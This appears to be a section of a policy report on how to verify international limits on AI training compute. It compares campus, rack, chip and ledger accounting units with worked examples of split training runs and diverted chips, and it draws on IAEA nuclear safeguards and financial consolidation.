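Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use the company as the unit. They want AI companies to slow down by spending less of their compute on making models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Because the limit applies to how a company divides its compute, the unit has to cover all of that compute, wherever the chips are.

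Each company would log every job's GPU-hours, chip type, user and time. For inference, it would also log the model and whether the output feeds into training, because most of a reinforcement learning run can otherwise appear in the accounts as inference. The company would convert the GPU-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs into categories and estimate how much compute was idle. It would publish the shares of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

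Dean and Larsen count work as "capabilities" if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a precise definition is difficult, so the sorting can be disputed. They therefore suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects from outside that category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If wrongly labelled projects used 10% of the compute outside the category, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If they used 2%, the chance would be about 45%.

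A company-wide ledger can include every part of a distributed run, but it fails the tests of visible transfers and a countable stock. A company has no gates to watch, and the log fields that Dean and Larsen list don't include the site. The boundary can also move, because the company could have another firm do research on chips that never appear in the ledger. Dean and Larsen name external compute as one of the loopholes that worry them most. They recommend that companies explicitly state that they aren't using it and be legally liable for false reports.

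They don't consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This figure is a projection, not an audit result.

### One campus under different rules

The definitions would treat the reference campus quite differently, even though its hardware is the same in every case.

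| Rule or proposal | Treatment of the reference campus |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No report if each building counts as a data center |
| 2024 reporting proposal | A report if the links between buildings are fast enough |
| Validated End User programme | Inventory logs and half-yearly reports, if the campus is abroad and BIS has approved it |
| Baker | 100,000 entries, one for each chip |
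| Draft treaty | A declared facility, because even one rack exceeds the limit |
| Harack and colleagues | One data center or five, with monitored connections |
| Dean and Larsen | Part of a company's total, with no separate entry |

The EU's reporting scheme would also cover a campus of this size, but mainly to collect data on energy and water use.

Much of the variation in units comes from the purpose of each rule. A limit on possession needs a physical unit, because an owner can break it with a chip that is switched off in a warehouse. A company can break a limit on use without moving any hardware, so the verifier needs an account of the computing work. The American reporting rules limited neither possession nor use, so a definition that missed some clusters was acceptable.

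The purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. If Dean and Larsen's 6% refers to a company's total compute, a declared share of 20% for capabilities work could really be 26%. That is still far below 66%, so auditors could confirm a large slowdown. But for a company with ten reference campuses, 6% is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a month. That ledger couldn't be used to enforce a rule against 10^26 FLOP training runs, because the company could complete one in about seven weeks with compute that falls within the margin of error.

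## Would a combination of units detect what a single unit misses?

A combination would detect more, because each unit misses different things. A campus account can reveal missing chips and large amounts of undeclared work, but not a training run or a customer's work split across several sites. A ledger of runs and customers can reveal those, but not missing chips. Combining the two means more records, more false alarms and longer waits, and it would still miss work hidden by a wrong estimate of utilization.

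### Three campuses and four violations

Suppose a state has three reference campuses, A, B and C, with 300,000 chips in total. One operator owns A and B and sells their capacity as a single cloud region. A second operator owns C. Inspectors count the chips every quarter, and each campus closes its chip-hour account every month.

The agreement in this example bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. Each campus has to report its share of a run if that share reaches 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Operators have to report any customer who uses more than 5 million chip-hours in a quarter, and no customer may use more than 10^25 FLOP in a quarter without approval. Four things then go wrong:

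- Someone removes 1,000 chips from campus A. Elsewhere, they could deliver about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.
- Campus A does undeclared work on 5% of its chips for 60 days. This takes 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10^25 FLOP.
- A developer trains a 10^26 FLOP model on a third of each campus for 29 days. Each campus's share is only 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so none of them has to report it.
- A customer uses 4 million chip-hours at each operator in one quarter. The total is about 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither operator has to report the customer.

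| Violation | Unit that would show it | Record | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed chips | Campus, with a chip register | Gate log or sample of serial numbers | The same day at a guarded gate, otherwise at the next quarterly count |
| Undeclared work | Campus, then rack | Unexplained chip-hours | When the first monthly account closes |
| Divided run | None of the physical units | Ledger of runs | Two weeks with weekly reports, a month with monthly ones |
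| Divided customer | None of the physical units | Ledger of customers | End of the quarter |

The campus is a convenient unit for detecting the removed chips because inspectors can guard its gates and check a sample of its chips' serial numbers. A sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including a missing chip. Counting racks would reveal the removal only if the operator took whole racks or inspectors opened some of the remaining ones. Power readings would hardly help because 1,000 chips account for 1% of the campus's IT load.

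The undeclared work adds five percentage points to campus A's unexplained share. If that share normally varies between 2% and 6%, it will be at least 7%, and the rack accounts can show where the work took place. But in an account for the whole cloud region, the same work adds only 2.5 points. If the region's share would otherwise have been 3% that month, it would rise to 5.5%, too low to give anyone a reason to investigate.

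For the divided run, the region's account would show 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP at campuses A and B, which is more than either campus alone but still below the prohibited size. A ledger covering all three campuses would show the whole run. With weekly reports, its total would reach 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP after two weeks, when each campus had contributed only 1.6 × 10^25. The verifier could then question the developer roughly two weeks before the run reached the prohibited size.

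*Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among cloud providers to avoid oversight. In banking, structuring means splitting a large cash deposit into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. A verifier might notice that chips at different providers were communicating, but according to the paper, this would probably be difficult unless the providers share information. The participants in INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the interval to disguise the pattern. The customer with jobs at two operators may leave even less evidence in the traffic, because those jobs may be unrelated.

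### How a nested scheme would work

The units could be nested, with each level supplying the details for the next. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity, and a register would record its rack. Each rack would have a list of its chips, and each campus would keep a balance of its hardware. A ledger would cover use at all three campuses and label every block of chip-hours with a campus, a customer and, for training, a run identifier.

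The checks among the physical levels are mostly addition. The rack lists and the list of spares should add up to the campus's stock. If the same identity appears in two racks, at least one entry is false. The hardware balance then limits the ledger to 72 million chip-hours per campus in a 30-day month.

In the month of the divided run, the combined accounts might look like this, in millions of chip-hours:

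| | Campus A | Campus B | Campus C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided run | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| Other verified work | 38.9 | 40.1 | 37.0 | 116.0 |
| Verified idle time | 6.4 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 20.4 |
| Unexplained | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Available | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 216.0 |

Each column has to match the hardware, and each row has to comply with the agreement. Inspectors at a campus can check its column without knowing anything about the other two campuses, and a central body can check the rows without visiting a campus.

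The columns also make it harder to falsify the rows. If campus A's operator deleted its 23.1 million chip-hours of the run from the ledger, the unexplained share would rise from 5% to 37%. The operator could instead add those chip-hours to an honest customer's account, but if customers also report their use, that customer's report would no longer match the ledger.

The ledger can also provide some evidence of missing chips. Without the 1,000 chips, campus A can supply only 71.28 million chip-hours in a month, so an operator who still claims 72 million has to invent 720,000 chip-hours of work or idle time. This is a weak check because 1% of the campus's capacity is well within normal variation, but it gives the operator one more record to falsify.

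### What would still pass

The undeclared work could still pass, with every chip in its rack and every row and column adding up, if the operator runs its declared work more efficiently than the verifier assumes. With 62 million chip-hours of verified work at campus A, a true utilization of 42.5% instead of the assumed 40% would free about 3.6 million chip-hours a month, enough for the undeclared work.

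People can also falsify the identities that the ledger depends on, for example by registering one run as three or renting through a company with hidden owners. More hardware records wouldn't help with either problem.

The matching checks work best when different people keep the records. If the operator produces the rack lists, the campus balance and the ledger from the same database, it can change all three at once. Even two operators may not be independent, because a government that wants to break the agreement can tell both to file matching reports. So at least one record at each stage should come from someone else, such as an inspector at the gate, the chipmaker or a customer in another country.

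Baker and colleagues propose "six layers of verification" that use different kinds of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A full version of any one layer is meant to verify compliance by itself. The levels of a nested account can't do that, because the campus balance contains no information about customers and the ledger's ceiling comes from the campus balance.

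None of the four levels covers chips that were never declared. One response is to lower the size at which a cluster must be included in the accounts, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. It also suggests having intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though skilled adversaries might hide those transfers.

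### How nuclear inspectors look at a whole state

The IAEA combines facility accounts with an evaluation of the whole state. It used to concentrate on inspecting declared facilities, which is partly why it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

For a state whose agreement covers all its peaceful nuclear material, the IAEA now has three general objectives: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The removed chips correspond to the first objective and the undeclared work to the second. A nested compute account would miss the equivalent of the third.

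The agency's analysts work out the plausible ways a state could obtain material for a weapon and plan inspections around them. They also compare the state's reports with inspection results, trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other governments. A compute agency could similarly list the ways a state might reach 10^26 FLOP, such as diverting chips, misusing declared campuses, buying chips secretly or renting them abroad. It could then look for evidence of each, for example a chip import that no campus recorded.

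Nuclear inspectors sometimes visit several facilities at the same time, so that one can't borrow material from another and have it counted twice. If inspectors counted chips at all three campuses on the same day, nobody could replace the 1,000 missing chips with chips from campus B.

A state has to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency before exporting more than a set amount of nuclear material, whether in one shipment or in several smaller ones to the same country within three months. A compute agreement could similarly add up a customer's use at every operator over three months, to detect use that is split among them.

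The agency also matches shipments with receipts and tells states about unmatched ones, but it ignores differences below about 0.002 of a significant quantity, which is 16 grams for plutonium. If 10^26 FLOP were the agreed significant quantity for compute, the same fraction would be 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about what 16 H100s deliver in a year. A verifier could use such a cutoff to avoid investigating every small mismatch.

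A state-level evaluation still covers only one state, though. If campus C were in a neighbouring country, evaluating either state alone would miss both the divided run and the divided customer. To detect them, the two evaluations would have to use the same ledger.

### What financial consolidation adds

A company with several subsidiaries publishes consolidated accounts that treat the whole group as one business. When one subsidiary sells something to another, both record the transaction, but the group has gained nothing from outside. The accountants therefore cancel the sale against the purchase and keep only transactions with outsiders.

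Compute accounts need the same step because cloud companies rent capacity from one another. Suppose the operator of campuses A and B sells 10 million chip-hours to the operator of campus C, which resells them to its customers. Both operators report selling 10 million chip-hours, so the ledger will count the same hours twice unless the verifier leaves out the sale between the operators.

If the operators report different amounts, the difference remains after the cancellation. Suppose the seller reports 10 million chip-hours and the buyer only 8 million. The remaining 2 million, enough for about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, could be a billing error or use by a customer the buyer left out.

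Cancelling too much would let operators hide undeclared work. The first operator could claim that it sold the 7.2 million chip-hours it used for undeclared work to the second, which would confirm the purchase. If the verifier removed both entries, nobody would have to say what the chips did. The verifier should cancel only the transfer between the operators and still require them to name a final user for every chip-hour or prove that the chips were idle.

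Pooled campus totals have the same weakness as consolidated accounts, where profits at some subsidiaries can hide a loss at another. The verifier would still need the separate campus accounts.

### Records, inspectors and delay

The number of records depends mostly on the smallest unit and how often the operator reports it.

| Detail for the three campuses | Entries in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| Hourly record for every chip | 216 million |
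| Daily record for every rack | 125,000 |
| Monthly balance for every campus | 3 |

Computers can easily handle the larger number of accounts, but people have to investigate the alarms. The IAEA generally accepts a false alarm probability of around 1% when it tests for missing material. If a verifier tested each campus account monthly with that false alarm rate, the three campuses would produce about one false alarm every three years. Testing all 4,167 racks separately would produce about 42 false alarms a month. The verifier could set a stricter alarm threshold for racks, but would then miss more real violations. It might be better to examine a campus's rack accounts only when the campus account looked wrong.

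Inspectors are the main cost of the hardware balance. If four inspectors spend three days at each campus every quarter, the three campuses need 144 person-days a year, or 48 each. That is just under the 50 that IAEA rules allow for routine inspections at a reactor or sealed store. Guarding the gates around the clock with two inspectors at each campus, in eight-hour shifts, would take 6,570 person-days a year, or about 22 full-time inspectors by the agency's definition of a person-year.

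Existing agencies would struggle to provide these people. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS, the US export-control agency, for fiscal year 2027, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says even this wouldn't fully close its resource gap. The paper suggests using cheap checks to decide when expensive ones are needed. For chip location, this means continuous delay-based checks, occasional video inspections, and visits to sites that are high-risk or have suspicious results. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

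A nested scheme also has to wait for its slowest report. Reports of nuclear inventory changes are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes occur. If compute accounts had the same deadline, undeclared work that began on 1 March would end on 29 April, the day before the March account was due. The divided run would be over by the end of March, a month before it had to appear in the ledger. Automatic weekly reports would avoid most of this delay, but they would also reveal more about a developer's timetable.

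### The case for starting with one unit

A simple system could start with the campus alone. The state would declare every campus above an agreed size and list its chips, and inspectors would count a sample each quarter. This would probably reveal the removed chips. It wouldn't detect undeclared work until operators also kept chip-hour accounts, and it would miss the divided run and the divided customer.

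The main argument for starting this way is that it could be done soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says physical inspections could start immediately if governments allowed access to the sites, while most of the other methods it examines need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates inspections as deployable today, though they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. It cites an AI auditing framework whose strictest level adds continuous monitoring and destructive hardware tests, which its creators don't yet consider feasible.

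An early count would also make later accounts more accurate. A hardware balance needs an opening stock, and a late count gives the state more time to hide chips beforehand. Later levels could use the same list, since calculating available chip-hours in a ledger requires the number of chips.

China already collects national compute statistics using fairly large units. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a system in which operators report every quarter, inspectors visit at least one-tenth of machine rooms, chosen at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and traffic meters. The accounts convert different processors to a single measure of peak speed. This shows that a large country can run such a system, but its purpose is to measure total capacity, not to catch a cheating government.

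If inspectors visited one-tenth of the 60 data halls on the three campuses, they would see six. If all the missing chips had been removed from one hall, the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of visiting it. Sampling serial numbers from the whole campus would work much better and wouldn't need a more complicated accounting unit.

A campus-only system with chip-hour accounts could also give some warning of a divided run if it dropped the reporting threshold for individual runs. Each campus would declare all its training compute, and the verifier would add up the totals. If the declarations were accurate and the sum stayed below 10^26 FLOP, no prohibited run could have taken place at those campuses in that period. A higher sum would justify questions but wouldn't prove a violation, because three legal runs of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP add up to about the same total as one illegal run. This would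 work best in a state that used most of its chips for inference. The three campuses can together perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a month, so heavy use for legal training could push the sum past 10^26 FLOP.

The drawback of starting with a simple system is that governments may never agree to expand it. The nuclear system relied mainly on facility accounts after 1972. The IAEA began a program to strengthen it in 1993, but some of the new measures needed extra legal authority from states, and the model protocol for granting that authority came only in 1997. In 1999, the agency concluded for the first time that all of a state's nuclear material was in peaceful use. AI developers could build several generations of data centers in that time. An agreement that begins with campus counts could avoid part of this delay by giving the verifier the right to request run and customer records from the start,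 even if they can't yet be included in the ledger.
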